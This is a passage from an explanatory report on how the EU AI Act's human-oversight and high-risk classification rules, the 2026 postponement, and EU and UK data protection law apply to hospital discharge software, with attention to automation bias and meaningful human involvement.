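The AI Act became law in 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system (here the software company), from the deployer, who uses it (here the hospital). *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both.

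The article lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies them to the discharge software.

| What overseers must be able to do | In the discharge case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | See that the forecast covers falls but not loneliness, and spot a fall counted twice |
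| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a recommendation can sway them, especially late in a shift |
| Interpret the output correctly | Recognise that "care home recommended" depends on the hospital's weights |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Choose the flat although the software prefers the care home |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt the forecasts if they are clearly wrong |

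When a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, the article generally also requires two competent people to confirm each match. It requires only one person for other decisions, even one that leads to a patient losing her home.

Article 14 of the AI Act uses the term "automation bias" and defines it only briefly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they point out that it names no other. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, so a provider might comply by making users too suspicious of the system, and patients would be harmed when doctors rejected good forecasts.

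Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will think they can meet the duty just by notifying users, for example with a sentence in the manual warning doctors about automation bias. They argue for a stricter reading, in which providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias, because the article demands effective oversight.

Many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control, including workload, training and tiredness. The Act leaves these to the deployer. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a duty to address that bias into the article.

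Together, the two articles cover some of the conditions for fair responsibility, namely knowledge of the system, competence and authority. Time might count as "support", though the Act doesn't make that explicit. Neither article requires a real alternative, such as an available carer, or protects a doctor from being penalised for overriding the software.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single decision rarely proves bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, for instance by checking the times recorded for each decision. A log showing that a doctor approved 50 plans in ten minutes would be hard to justify.

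Oversight is harder still when nobody agrees on the right decision. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider counts a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If a company interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, so the result counts as unfair. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably see no problem. Discharge decisions don't have an agreed ratio at all.

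### Systems that only support a decision

A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas such as education, employment and essential public services. The discharge software could fall under the first if it counts as a medical device, or the second if a public authority uses it to decide who qualifies for publicly funded care.

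Article 6(3) offers a way out, but only from the Annex III route. A listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
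- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, a system doesn't materially influence a decision if it has no impact on the decision's substance, and therefore none on its outcome. The test is demanding, but the provider applies it to its own product. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the product goes on sale, and that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it through automation bias. Article 14, the Act's safeguard against automation bias, doesn't apply to exempt systems, so it is missing where a provider has exempted a system after overlooking that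 bias.

A program that flags marks that depart from a teacher's usual pattern seems to fit the third condition. But a teacher who has given a weak student an unusually high mark may lower it on seeing the flag, without rereading the essay. *EU AI Act Part 3*, a guide by the software company Airia, interprets "proper" review as considering the flag together with all the original evidence. Under that reading, the teacher would have to reread the essay, but the provider can't ensure that they do.

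The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, would close part of this gap. They state that a provider can't exempt a system from high-risk classification just by requiring a human to be involved. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task, or improves finished work. Providers also can't avoid the classification by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the modules are assessed together.

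Systems that profile people can't use the exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's health, so a fall forecast would almost certainly count. For other systems, the test is difficult to apply because it starts from what the provider intends, while the system's actual influence depends on how users respond. A trial that randomly assigns recommendations could measure that influence. If the recommendations shifted users' choices by 30 percentage points, the provider could hardly claim that the system had no material influence.

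### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Parliament voted for this regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the regulation's text. Both institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, confirms Parliament's vote, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date.

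The delay was partly due to technical standards not being ready. These matter because providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so providers still had no official standard for human oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Laux and Ruschemeier worry that it demands too little.

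The regulation didn't amend Article 14, but other changes affect how soon and how fully the article will protect patients. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can go on selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The European Union also allowed the Commission to limit duties under the Act, including human oversight, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. It softened a general duty on staff training too, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

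### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Data protection law restricts decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The article doesn't define human involvement, but under guidance from European regulators it must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

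In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores banks used to decide on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, a decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on an automated one, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. A hospital could therefore comply with the AI Act, train its doctors about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if the doctors nearly always did what the software recommended.

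The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the standard for human involvement | Guidance and court rulings | The statute itself, which ministers can supplement by regulation |
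| Solely automated decisions without sensitive data | Only with explicit consent, for a contract, or where a law authorises them | Generally lawful with safeguards |
| Solely automated decisions using health data | Only with explicit consent, or under a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar restrictions |
| Main safeguards | A human can intervene, and the person can give their view and contest the decision | The same, plus a duty to provide information about the decision |

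EU and UK law differ less for the discharge software than the table might suggest, because the software uses health data. A doctor who signs every plan unread would probably fail both tests. A doctor who reads each plan and then almost always agrees is a harder case. An EU patient could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the software made the decision. A UK patient could point to the role of profiling, but it is uncertain how much weight the courts will give it.

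The difference is larger where no sensitive data are involved. A UK company could let software reject job applicants by itself if it provided the safeguards, while an EU company would need one of the three grounds.

EU law may change too. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They still had to negotiate with Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remained in force.

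### Does the law require the conflict to be shown?

None of these laws requires software to show its user a value conflict. Article 14 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could meet its wording with a screen that displays an accurate fall forecast, a warning about automation bias and an override button, but omits the patient's wish to go home.

A lawyer could try to derive such a duty from the requirement that overseers can interpret the output correctly. A doctor who reads "Recommended: care home" as a medical finding has misinterpreted the output. On this argument, the provider must at least disclose the weights. The argument is reasonable but untested, and it wouldn't help with a conflict that the software never detected.

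Other provisions give the person affected a right to information. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions based on Annex III systems, and the GDPR entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The patient might learn through either that the hospital put safety first, but by then she may have given up her flat.

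In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of reasonable alternatives. Whether a risk is material depends partly on what matters to the particular patient, so the doctor has to find that out. The duty concerns treatment and falls on the doctor, whatever the decision-support software displays.

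The missing standards on human oversight could fill part of this gap. Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on automation bias. The standards could also require any system that ranks options to show which values the ranking depends on and who set the weights. For now, a hospital that wants this information on the screen has to write it into its contract with the supplier.
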